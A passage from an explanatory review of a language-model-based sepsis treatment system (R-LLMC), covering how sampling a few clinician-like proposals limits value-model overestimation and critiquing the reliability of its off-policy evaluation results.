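A policy that optimises a score less thoroughly has less chance to find its errors. Designers can stop training early, take small steps away from the clinicians' policy, as Raghu and colleagues did, or compare fewer treatments. Pei and colleagues take the last approach in their system, R-LLMC. Every four hours, it chooses a treatment in four steps:

1. A language model reads the patient's current measurements as text and gives a probability for each of the 25 actions. It has learned only to copy clinicians.
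2. The system draws N actions from these probabilities, usually eight. The same action can come up more than once.
3. A frozen value model estimates the long-term outcome of each action.
4. The system sets aside actions on which the value model's two estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none, and picks the one with the highest value.

The value model combines three networks trained on final outcomes, scored +1 for survival and −1 for death. It estimates the eventual result of giving a treatment in the current state, while PosNegDM's mortality classifier estimates a patient's chance of survival from a single state. Both can be wrong, and picking the highest score from either favours overestimates.

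N limits the effect of such an error. If the value model ranks one action highest and the language model gives it probability p, the system chooses it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Probability from the language model | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Direct maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 83% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 100% |

The system can choose an action at most N times as often as the language model would, so a treatment that the language model almost never proposes stays rare even if the value model greatly overrates it. However, the chance of receiving such a treatment at least once grows over a long stay. If the language model proposed an action 1% of the time and the value model scored it highest in each of ten windows, the patient would have a 55% chance of receiving it at least once.

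Pei and colleagues trained the system on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients and evaluated it on the records of 500 others, of whom 15.2% died. The table gives the estimated values, with fitted Q evaluation (FQE) in the last column. "Direct maximisation" means choosing whichever of the 25 actions has the highest value.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (fitted model) | 0.667 | 0.567 |
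| R-LLMC, N = 1 | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| R-LLMC, N = 4 | 0.977 | 0.687 |
| R-LLMC, N = 8 | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Direct maximisation | 0.931 | 0.684 |

With eight proposals (N = 8), the doubly robust estimate of the gain over the clinicians is 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Going from four proposals to eight added nothing, probably because the language model often proposes the same few actions. Eight draws contained only 4.6 different actions on average. Direct maximisation scored about as well, but its choices differed more from those in the records.

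The gain is implausibly large. If stays were the same length, a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% of patients died. The FQE gain of 0.118 is smaller but still corresponds to about six fewer deaths per 100 patients, several times the mortality differences in the large fluid trials.

The doubly robust estimate also depends on very few patients. Its effective sample size is 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounts for two thirds of the total weight. With N = 1, the policy imitates clinicians, yet its estimate is far below theirs, with an interval from −0.367 to 1.411. Pei and colleagues acknowledge the low effective sample size and note that their intervals do not include the uncertainty from retraining the models.

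They also tested the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where it chose only the vasopressor dose, and they refitted the value model to local records. The gain was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172), so it could be due to chance. In another test on MIMIC-III, they replaced the language model with a small neural network that also copies clinicians. The FQE estimate was 0.711, slightly higher than with the language model, which suggests the estimated gain comes from the selection step.

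The same selection step could work with a mortality classifier. The system would sample a few treatments that clinicians might choose, use a frozen state predictor to forecast the patient's next state after each, and pick the treatment with the highest predicted survival. This would loosely restrict the system to treatments clinicians use and, because it samples only a few, limit how far it can optimise against the classifier. It would still favour treatments that healthier patients tended to receive, and nobody appears to have tested it.
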